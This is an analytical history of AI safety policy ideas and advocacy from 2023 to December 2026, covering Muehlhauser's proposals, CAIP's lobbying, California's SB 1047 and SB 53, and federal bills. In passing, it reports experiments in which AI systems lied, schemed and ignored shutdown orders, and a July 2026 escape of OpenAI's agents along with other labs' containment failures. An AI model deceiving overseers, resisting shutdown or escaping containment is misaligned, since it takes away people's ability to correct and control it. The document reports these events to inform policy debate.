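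Muehlhauser wanted the government to track the most advanced chips, require a licence to bring large numbers of them together, and require a separate licence to develop a frontier model. Licensing depended on tracking because a developer could otherwise evade the rules by using a cluster that the government did not know about. The government would also find it hard to apply security rules without model licences, because it might not know which companies the rules covered.

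The security rules would cover staff and buildings as well as computers, and would apply while a model was still in training. They were meant to stop a thief or foreign government from taking a model that its developer had handled carefully. The government would also fund research on defending computer systems.

Developers would have to test frontier models for safety, with an independent auditor doing some of the testing. The government would fund research on alignment, how models work and how to evaluate them. Muehlhauser warned that the government would have to specify this research carefully, because money for loosely defined "safety" work could increase AI capabilities faster than the ability to control them. A narrow exception to antitrust law would let competing developers work together on safety and security.

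Companies would report certain accidents and near misses, as airlines do, so that regulators could learn from them before a larger accident happened. Many reports could stay confidential. Clearer liability for physical and financial harm would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety. Large computing clusters would have a way to shut down quickly, such as a power switch that hackers could not disable because it was not connected to any network. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had no such switch.

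Most of these ideas resemble goals that were popular before ChatGPT. The table compares eight of the ideas with goals from Aird's public account of the survey, including the auditing organisations that respondents themselves proposed.

| Goal with support in late 2022 | Muehlhauser's idea in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Secure and monitor large computing clusters | Track advanced chips and license large clusters |
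| Spend public money on security features for AI chips | Require security features on the most advanced chips |
| Set up independent AI auditing organisations | Require testing, partly by an independent auditor |
| Spend public money on AI safety research | Fund specific kinds of safety research |
| Spend public money on cybersecurity research | Fund research on defensive information security |
| Improve coordination among leading companies | Allow cooperation on safety under antitrust law |
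| Improve a database of AI incidents | Require companies to report certain incidents |
| Increase liability for harm from AI products | Clarify developers' liability for harm |

The aims are similar, but Muehlhauser was more willing to use the law. For chips, audits and incident reports, he turned calls for money or new institutions into legal requirements. The four ideas missing from the table (software export controls, licences for frontier models, security requirements, and shutdown mechanisms) would also mostly restrict companies.

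### How tentative the ideas were

Muehlhauser wrote that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that there were many ways each could turn out to be "net-negative", even if he was right about the strategic situation. None was detailed enough to carry out immediately. Some experts supported each idea and others opposed it. He said his post should not convince anyone because it left out most of his reasoning. A reader of a forum copy by Lizka (2023), *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share that reasoning, but the thread contains no answer.

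In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to know which goals would "clearly" improve the odds of a good outcome. In 2023, he listed policies that he "tentatively" thought would do so. These views are compatible, so part of the change was in how confident he needed to be before publishing a policy idea, rather than in how confident he was.

In the post, Muehlhauser also touched on three of the five questions that Flynn thought nobody could answer in 2017. He wanted clearer liability for AI accidents, but did not say whether developers should have to pay when they had not been careless. He thought tighter copyright rules for training data might be good because they would slow AI down, but had not made it a priority to find out. He had changed his mind about government spending.

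A year earlier, he had been weakly in favour of what he called "US boosting", which included subsidies for chip manufacturing and public funding for AI research. Recent analyses had turned him weakly against it, largely because these policies would probably make transformative AI arrive sooner. He wrote that more analysis could change his mind back. Skilled immigration might be an exception because it moves talent between countries instead of creating more, but immigrants might speed up AI more in the United States than they would have elsewhere.

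Muehlhauser's reversal on chip subsidies is the only clear one in the post, and it supports some of the earlier caution. Congress passed large chip subsidies in July 2022, when Muehlhauser might still have welcomed them, given his weak support. A longtermist who had campaigned for them could have regretted it within a year. However, a weak reversal can follow from a small change in belief. If subsidies would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, lowering the chance of good from 55 percent to 45 percent changes their expected value from 10 to −10, and neither estimate would have justified campaigning very hard.

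### Cowen's criticism

The economist Tyler Cowen responded on Marginal Revolution in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*. He accepted some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, as they did when approving new iPhones. His view of licences, security rules and testing depended on how strict they would be and who would decide. He opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm from its use.

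Cowen objected most strongly to the security features on chips, which he thought would create "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and drive activity underground. He asked whether he would still be allowed to bring in a computer from Mexico. He also thought the proposal itself would damage the reputation of effective altruism.

Muehlhauser's proposal covered only the most advanced chips, so an ordinary laptop would not have qualified. But a fixed threshold covers more people as technology improves. If the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, what cost $1 billion in 2023 would cost about $63 million in 2033. Regulators could raise the threshold to avoid this, but better algorithms might let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Cowen exaggerated the rules' initial scope, but he was right to worry about how far they could spread.

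Cowen also asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations without cutting the government subsidies that speed AI up, and sarcastically suggested banning Canadian researchers. Muehlhauser had partly answered this in a footnote that weakly opposed new subsidies and discussed immigration. But he did not propose ending existing programmes, which would be a fairly direct way for a government to slow AI down. Cowen's complaint that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals is a fair criticism of the post, which contains no model and little argument.

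Another reader, who had just been complaining about the lack of good concrete proposals, asked for a full post on each idea so that people with different perspectives could criticise it. The same reader suggested that leading companies might adopt some measures, such as shutdown mechanisms, without a law. Someone else thought any regulation was premature because existing AI was nothing like general intelligence. Publication had given the field some of the outside criticism that klevanoff had wanted in 2017.

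### What explains the change

Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since 2021, but he did not list the changes. He said he was publishing because many people had asked him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. This explains the timing of the post better than it explains his support for the policies. People in the field gave other reasons, and some further ones seem plausible, but the strength of the evidence for them varies.

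#### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the demand for proposals

Survey respondents already favoured monitoring chips, auditing models and making developers liable before ChatGPT's release, which is good evidence that ChatGPT did not create the support for these goals. The political opportunity to pursue them grew after its release. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, told 80,000 Hours in July 2023 that policy had gone better than expected over the previous six months, mainly because ChatGPT had persuaded people that AI systems were capable and important. Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House that spring, and Sam Altman testified before the Senate in May.

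Longtermists responded by quickly publishing several pieces on policy. Forum posts that link to *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* include reading lists on AI policy and on slowing AI, both published the same day as Muehlhauser's post. A policy database followed in June and a post on incident reporting in July.

For most policies, this made waiting more harmful but did not change whether the policy itself was good or bad. A licence for large training runs does the same good or harm whether or not officials have asked for it, but a group that delays may miss its best chance to influence the details. Aird thought that some of this opportunity would last because AI would keep attracting attention, but that public debate would gradually settle into patterns that were harder to change.

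Public warnings about AI are a partial exception, because the events of 2022 and 2023 may really have turned them from harmful to useful. Aird and others had long worried that telling governments and entrepreneurs how powerful AI could become would encourage them to race to build it. Once ChatGPT had made the subject famous, further warnings could do less of this damage. Aird still considered them risky but thought it had become better to say sensible things to governments, companies and the public.

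#### Rules that were coming anyway

Anderljung also said that AI policy was "becoming real". Governments and companies were already taking action, so people in the field could ask what a good version of a planned measure would look like instead of choosing from every possible policy. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and the British government published a white paper on regulation in March 2023.

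This can make it beneficial to take part in policymaking even when the policy itself is still harmful. Suppose a hasty licensing law would do 30 units of harm, a careful one would do 5, and proposing the careful law ensures that it passes. The proposal does 5 units of harm if there would otherwise be no law, but prevents 25 if the hasty law would otherwise pass. Making the proposal is therefore better in expectation than staying silent whenever the chance of the hasty law is more than one in six.

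Klevanoff had made the same argument in 2017, when there were far fewer signs of legislation on advanced AI. By mid-2023 the evidence for it was far better. But the argument applies only to policies that governments were already considering, and there was no comparable movement towards, say, power switches for data centres.

#### Shorter timelines

If people had come to expect transformative AI much sooner, they would have had less time to wait for research. The survey's respondents gave a median date of about 2042, well before the date of about 2060 that Aird reported from a survey of machine-learning researchers. But a single survey cannot show whether the respondents' expectations had changed. Muehlhauser had already said in 2021 that the crucial period might start as early as 2025, and he does not say in his 2023 post that he had come to expect it sooner.

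GPT-4 may well have shortened many people's timelines, but this explanation has the weakest direct evidence. Shorter timelines would also mostly affect how much is lost by waiting. They might change whether some policies do more good than harm, since a measure that takes fifteen years to work is of little use if AI arrives in ten, but none of the people discussed here gave this as a reason for favouring a policy.

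#### Computing power as something to regulate

The growing importance of computing power is a better-supported explanation for the change, and it could affect whether a policy did good or harm. Enthusiasm for regulating computing power came before ChatGPT. Aird recalled that senior people in the field were already keen on the idea at a private conference in September 2022, a month before the American export controls. Anderljung said that if more capable systems needed ever more computing power, the field knew roughly which systems to worry about and which handful of organisations would build them.

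In 2016, Karnofsky feared that regulation would slow harmless and useful AI, and in 2022 Shah worried that limits on "general AI" would miss companies that described their products differently. A threshold for computing power reduces both problems, because most companies fall below it and a careless developer cannot escape it by calling its model a tool. Licensing only the few largest training runs may therefore do good even if regulating AI in general would do harm.

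The threshold does not address the objection that American rules could give other countries the lead. It also depends on the most capable systems continuing to need a great deal of computing power. Anderljung expected this but admitted that the field could be wrong about how developers would build such systems.

#### People already in government

By 2023, some members of the field had the experience that Flynn and Muehlhauser had told newcomers to get. Anderljung had spent much of 2022 on secondment to the British Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist, and former CSET staff had helped write the chip controls in Washington. *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is an interview with Collins, who had worked on AI policy at both DeepMind and the White House. Muehlhauser noted that experts had begun drafting details for most of his ideas.

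The evidence that having people in government caused the change is circumstantial, since neither Muehlhauser nor Aird gave it as a reason. People in government made it easier to turn proposals into policy, which increases the effect of both good and bad proposals. They could make a proposal more likely to help than harm only by spotting mistakes in a draft or by giving the field better information about how officials would apply it.

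#### Better research

Muehlhauser credited "recent analyses" with reversing his view on American subsidies, so research changed at least one influential person's mind about a policy. It is harder to find a study that did the opposite and turned doubt about a regulation into support. Muehlhauser also cautioned that none of the twelve policies had received enough scrutiny, which suggests that research had not settled whether they were good ideas.

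Some simple work had also not yet been done. In mid-2023, Aird's team was compiling a database of policies the US government might adopt within five to ten years to reduce AI risk. Aird found it odd that nobody had done this before, and said the field was so small that no one had got round to it. This supports Sam Hilton's impression from 2021 that the field had neglected fairly tractable policy research.

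A later survey found much broader agreement, though on easier questions. In June 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported the responses of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. On average, 85 percent agreed with each statement. The participants included Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Dafoe (by then at DeepMind) and Matheny (by then at RAND).

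Almost all respondents wanted companies to assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside auditors. Support was weaker, though still positive on average, for registering large training runs with a government or notifying a government before a release. These two practices were among the lowest-ranked and are the closest on the list to Muehlhauser's licences.

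Schuett and colleagues also did not ask survey respondents how to carry out the practices, and left those details to future work. Flynn's list of robust recommendations lacked the same kind of detail.

Some of the old doubts also remain. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh still finds near-term AI policy confusing, apart from two recommendations, because many proposals that look good at first no longer do once one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Ben Garfinkel suggested much the same test when he commented on Flynn's draft.

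### The official steps of 2023

In July 2023, Anderljung and 25 co-authors suggested using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to identify frontier models. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials may not have taken the number from them, but official policy now used the field's preferred way of defining dangerous systems.

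The order also covered computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in less than twelve days, so the government could expect to learn about the equipment for a very large training run as well as the run itself. This was a mild version of Muehlhauser's ideas on tracking, licensing and testing, since companies had to report what they were doing but did not need permission.

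On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no binding limits. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, which gave the government some technical expertise of its own.

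The British institute survived a change of government and later became the AI Security Institute, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He needed only his signature to do so, although Flynn had warned that early policies would be hard to undo.

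## Advocacy since 2023 and the harms that had been feared

From 2023, several organisations asked Congress or a state legislature to pass statutes, which are harder to undo than executive orders. Their experience partly tests earlier warnings from funders such as Asya Bergal that dealing with policymakers could make AI safety partisan, leave a bad impression, produce bad rules or get in the way of better projects.

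### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025 and was unusually open about its fear of catastrophe. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as directly convincing Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. He came from outside the field's research circle. He had spent more than a decade as a product safety litigator and an adviser to nonprofits on legal compliance, according to CAIP's page *Jason Green-Lowe*.

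CAIP wrote a model law under which developers of the most capable systems would need a licence, independent auditors would test those systems, and the government would have emergency powers. The law would also change liability rules and require security features in hardware. Since Congress was unlikely to pass all this soon, CAIP also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced AI.

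In two years, CAIP's staff of about ten held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and ran eight briefings for more than 150 of them. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, and one edit gave a proposed safety office more power. None of this produced a law on catastrophic risk, and one former employee later wrote that nobody knew how much difference CAIP had made.

CAIP also made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two members of its founding team left early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen, who had found political change harder than he expected. In spring 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would have to close unless it raised money within 30 days. It did not raise enough and stopped work that summer.

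Green-Lowe told a reader that CAIP's main strategy was to have legislation ready, make sure people in Congress knew about it, and wait for a crisis. The crisis came in July 2026, about a year after CAIP closed. CAIP had cost roughly $2 million in total, and keeping it open until then would have cost about $1 million more. It is unclear whether CAIP, given its weaknesses, would have used the crisis well.

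### Three researchers for every advocate

While CAIP was running out of money, Green-Lowe published seven essays on what he thought had gone wrong in the field, which he summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). His central figure was 3.6 researchers for each advocate working on AI governance in the United States. He counted job titles on public websites and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He left out CAIP's own staff, government employees, most professors and everyone based in Britain. Allowing for researchers who also did some advocacy brought the ratio down to a little under three.

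Green-Lowe thought this was the wrong way round. He compared it to a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if only two people are on the site, both should be building. He saw advocates as the builders, because only they could change AI companies' incentives, and research helped only by making advocates more effective.

The 2022 chip export controls are a counterexample. Under Green-Lowe's method, the people behind them would have counted as researchers while they were at CSET and would have been left out once they joined the government. His comparison fits legislation better, because a bill needs hundreds of votes, which a few well-placed experts cannot supply.

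Green-Lowe also argued that the field had produced many "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody had turned into usable text or taken to anyone who could adopt them. He listed eleven. In 2021, for example, researchers had proposed that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on safety standards. Four years later, as far as he knew, nobody had drafted the letter that an official would have to sign. Others had recommended compulsory insurance for AI developers without working out how much cover to require.

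Drafting can expose problems that are easy to miss in a general proposal. Staffers kept asking CAIP which department should house its proposed regulator. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but people there told CAIP they did not want to enforce anything. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. All three of the major federal proposals of late 2026 include such an office.

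One commenter thought it healthy for a field to have far more ideas than drafts, because each stage of work should filter out some policies that look promising but turn out to be harmful or impractical. That is sensible if somebody does the filtering, but an idea that nobody drafts drops out without anyone learning whether it was good. Another commenter worried that groups were each pushing their own proposal without coordinating, although far more people agreed on the dangers than on the remedies. Green-Lowe had tried to coordinate them and found that sharing plans did little to unite organisations with different funders and principles.

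#### Whether the field still needed to wait

Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) addressed sign uncertainty. Muehlhauser had written in 2023 that he "tentatively" expected some policies to help. Green-Lowe thought this caution was out of date by 2025, because experiments had shown AI systems at least occasionally lying, scheming and ignoring orders to shut down. He wanted developers to have to consult someone else before releasing a billion-dollar model. This could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with legal protection for speaking out. He wrote that anyone who still doubted that safety rules were good should name a specific downside that might outweigh the benefits.

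That demand is fair, and it would have ruled out the merely conceivable objections that Flynn reported in 2017. For a light requirement, such as a second opinion before release, it is hard to name a harm that large. But Green-Lowe went further, claiming that any of a wide range of regulations would be better than none. Evidence that AI is dangerous supports having some rules, but it does much less to show whether a given licensing scheme would make developers more careful or would mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

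### The funders' side

Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to funders preferring the kind of work they knew. He looked up the staff who worked on AI safety grants at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Only one person clearly had several years' experience in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half advocate and half researcher, and ten people with a little political experience as 15 percent of an advocate each. This gave him the equivalent of five advocates and 19 academic-style researchers, or nearly four researchers per advocate.

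Researchers outnumber advocates however the five borderline people are classified, but the ratio of researchers to advocates ranges from 2.2 if all five count as advocates to 8.6 if all count as researchers. A shortage of advocates on the staff does not prove that the staff misjudged CAIP, and funders also consulted outsiders with political experience. Green-Lowe replied that many of these outsiders were quite junior, and that a funder could ignore them without explaining why.

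Open Philanthropy gave CAIP some reasons for not funding it. It thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It found CAIP's lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. It also wrote that several other groups were now doing great work and that there was too little money for all of them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said only that it knew of more promising opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe of a worry that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone.

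Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish criteria and score applications against them, as he had done for five years while running grant competitions for homeless shelters. The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to 5 but did not say what earned a point. The fund's manager replied that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. This was wrong, as Green-Lowe could cite several. However, progress towards a law is harder to measure than the number of beds in a shelter.

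A commenter warned small donors against stepping in where so many funders had declined, because the funders probably knew more than outsiders and people with damaging information often prefer to stay anonymous. Deferring to the funders is reasonable for a donor with no time to investigate, but the case for it is weaker when funders share advisers, because eight rejections may then reflect only two or three separate judgements. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted a specific criticism, such as that CAIP had offended particular people, but nobody gave him one.

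#### What Coefficient Giving funds

American tax law explains part of the shortage. An ordinary charity, called a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, can spend only a limited share of its money on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations cannot easily support it. One former CAIP employee guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million a year spent on AI safety, or 2.5 percent. The employee gave a wide range, from 1 to 15 percent, because many grants are private.

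According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Open Philanthropy gave large grants to both the charitable and the lobbying arm of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that works on present harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones. In the winter of 2024–25, Open Philanthropy's AI staff said they spent almost no time advocating particular policies themselves but supported many organisations that did, some of which advocated opposing policies. Most of the money still went to training people and to basic research, because the staff remained unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them.

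The same explanation called for "substantial regulatory guardrails" on the leading AI companies, a marked change from the doubts in 2020 about whether tighter regulation would help at all. It also described work with conservative audiences as urgent and neglected. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, did not think it was the right funder for some of that work, so the staff recommended those projects to other donors. Good Ventures later became willing to consider more of them.

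Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy lists four kinds of work that it supports through *Navigating Transformative AI*: technical safety research, governance and policy, training more people, and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. It reports more than 570 grants in the area and is seeking founders to start new institutions. Its description of governance work covers developing frameworks for safe and secure AI and does not mention lobbying. Several of its larger policy grants in 2025 went to GovAI, the Center for a New American Security and similar charities. The approach is the same as in its 2015–2020 grants, but on a larger scale and with a new emphasis on speed.

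### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The best test of the old warnings was a California state bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated the development of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, was one of its three outside sponsors.

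The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it. Opponents argued that it would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to use and modify, and that such rules should be national. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor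 that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do instead. Their report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

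| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and large developers must publish it |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
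| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It mainly requires developers to say what they are doing about catastrophic risk and then to do it. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest model covered, ten times the limit in SB 53.

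#### Whether the first bill spoiled the ground

In California, SB 53 became law within a year of the first bill's veto. It came from the same senator, used the same computing threshold and was signed by the same governor. People who feared early advocacy had expected a failed or clumsy attempt to make the next one harder, but the veto led to the report on which SB 53 was based. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the first bill, endorsed SB 53, and New York passed a similar law in 2025. This sequence fits fairly well with Klevanoff's 2017 argument that critics of a published proposal find its faults while there is still time to fix them.

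If Wiener had started with a transparency bill, California might have had one in 2024 and spent the following year arguing about audits. But that bill might then have been the most ambitious one under discussion and met the same opposition as SB 1047. Companies may have accepted SB 53 partly because they had seen the stricter alternative. Nobody can test this, but SB 1047 plainly did not make state legislation impossible, and the weaker SB 53 did not rule out stricter requirements later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement that SB 53 had left out.

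SB 1047 did cause harm outside California. Technology investors saw that a state could come close to regulating the largest models, and some of them organised to prevent that from happening again.

### Partisanship and money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose what they considered excessive regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's safety bill, who was running for Congress. Supporters of regulation responded by forming Public First, led by one former congressman from each party, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in 2028 to far exceed that in the 2026 midterms.

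The choice of target is good evidence that safety legislation provoked some of this spending. AI companies had many other reasons to enter politics, including data centres, copyright and chip exports, so much of the money would probably have come anyway. Both groups support Democrats and Republicans, so the fight is more between parts of the industry than between parties. Brockman has since changed his position somewhat, and co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence.

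Biden's 2023 executive order is stronger evidence for the fear of partisanship. In the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one reader argued that advocates had taken sensible technical proposals to whoever was in power, and that this alone had been enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe partly agreed. He thought it careless to back an order that only one party supported, particularly when the order would have reduced the danger only slightly, but he had not found Republican staffers hostile to the aim itself. Another reader thought the order had been worth it because it made testing for dangerous capabilities seem normal.

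For a time the pessimists seemed to be right. In May 2025, four months after President Trump revoked the order, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

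Republicans never united behind the ten-year ban. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The ban was also a response to far more than SB 1047, since states considered over a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of them about matters such as faked images, hiring and chatbots. Companies would have wanted a single national rule even if longtermists had never lobbied a legislature.

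By the autumn of 2026 the parties were closer than they had been for years. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Hashim and colleagues describe a proposal to require federal approval before a model's release as roughly what the Trump administration already does. Biden's order probably made AI safety more partisan, but only for about two years, and it did not prevent a Republican administration from adopting stricter controls when it saw a reason to.

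### Reputation

Bergal's worry about bad impressions has more support. After the October 2023 press reports on AI fellows in congressional offices, Politico published an article in December on RAND, a research organisation by then led by Jason Matheny. RAND had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. That month, leaders of the House science committee from both parties also questioned NIST's plans to fund outside work on AI safety. They complained that researchers in the field often cited one another and had not faced enough criticism from other experts.

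These complaints hurt because they were partly true. But they were mostly about advisers, fellowships and research grants, the quiet kinds of influence that cautious funders had preferred to campaigning. Critics could call a group like CAIP extreme, but hardly covert, since it announced what it wanted and why. Some of the hostility was also unavoidable, because once AI policy could cost companies money, their allies had a reason to investigate who was funding the other side.

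It is harder to say how much harm the coverage did. It gave opponents, including the Trump administration, a line of attack they still use, but it did not stop officials from listening. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about the existential threat from AI for years, much of it from companies and workers in California, which he represents in the Senate.

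### Bad rules and rules that stick

No rule that longtermists helped to pass has yet done clear, serious harm, apart from the disputed case of the chip export controls. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few such rules have passed and some have had little time to do harm. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

The threshold of 10^26 operations used in Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53 has begun to go out of date. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the leading American ones but was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newsom's objection to judging models by their size therefore had some merit, as did earlier doubts about relying on computing power. The threshold left a gap in the rules but did not make things worse, and SB 53 provides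 a way to close the gap by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

A federal statute would be a more serious test because it could be hard to repeal. CAIP's former employee estimated that Congress passes fewer than one full repeal of a major law per two-year term on average, and for this reason suggested giving AI laws an expiry date. The nearest thing so far to the bad permanent rule that people had feared was a compromise draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer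 Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The value of that exchange depends on what the states would otherwise have done. California and New York already had laws, and three years is a long time in AI. A safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI, unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Organised advocates helped to stop a doubtful rule here, which they could not have done by staying out of the debate.

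### Crowding out

Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, the fear of crowding out was reasonable, since a single poor meeting could use up all of that time. But attention is not fixed, and Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at CAIP's demonstration day, where researchers showed staffers some of the risks of AI, later attended other groups' AI events. CAIP's staff also reported that most offices were happy to talk. These are the impressions of people defending their own work, though nobody seems to have produced a case in which CAIP kept a better group from being heard.

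Competition for money was easier to see. Open Philanthropy mentioned the other groups in the field when it turned CAIP down, and the small pool of donors willing to pay for lobbying could not support them all. Here the later and better-regarded groups crowded out the early one, the reverse of what Bergal had feared. After CAIP closed, its former employee knew of no other organisation developing a comparably ambitious law, though eighteen months later members of Congress had written several.

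### Congress in December 2026

The political opening of 2026 followed the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and advocates did not create it. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed containment failures of their own, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI held an event on those failures in August, with a member of Congress as the main speaker. By then, the largest AI companies were asking for regulation themselves.

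Members of Congress soon proposed bills, but these were slow to reach a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted a week later that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In November two Democrats and a Republican published the outline of a broader bill, which became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 4 December Hashim and colleagues compared it with two other major proposals, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

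| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal standards |
| Republican sponsor | One | None | None |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

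Licences, outside testing, liability and emergency powers were all in CAIP's model law. This overlap does not show that CAIP influenced the new bills, because most of these ideas had circulated for years, and several were on Muehlhauser's 2023 list. It does suggest that legislators responded to the crisis with proposals people had been working on before it. As of early December, none of the three bills is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and any bill that this Congress does not pass before the next one meets in January will lapse.
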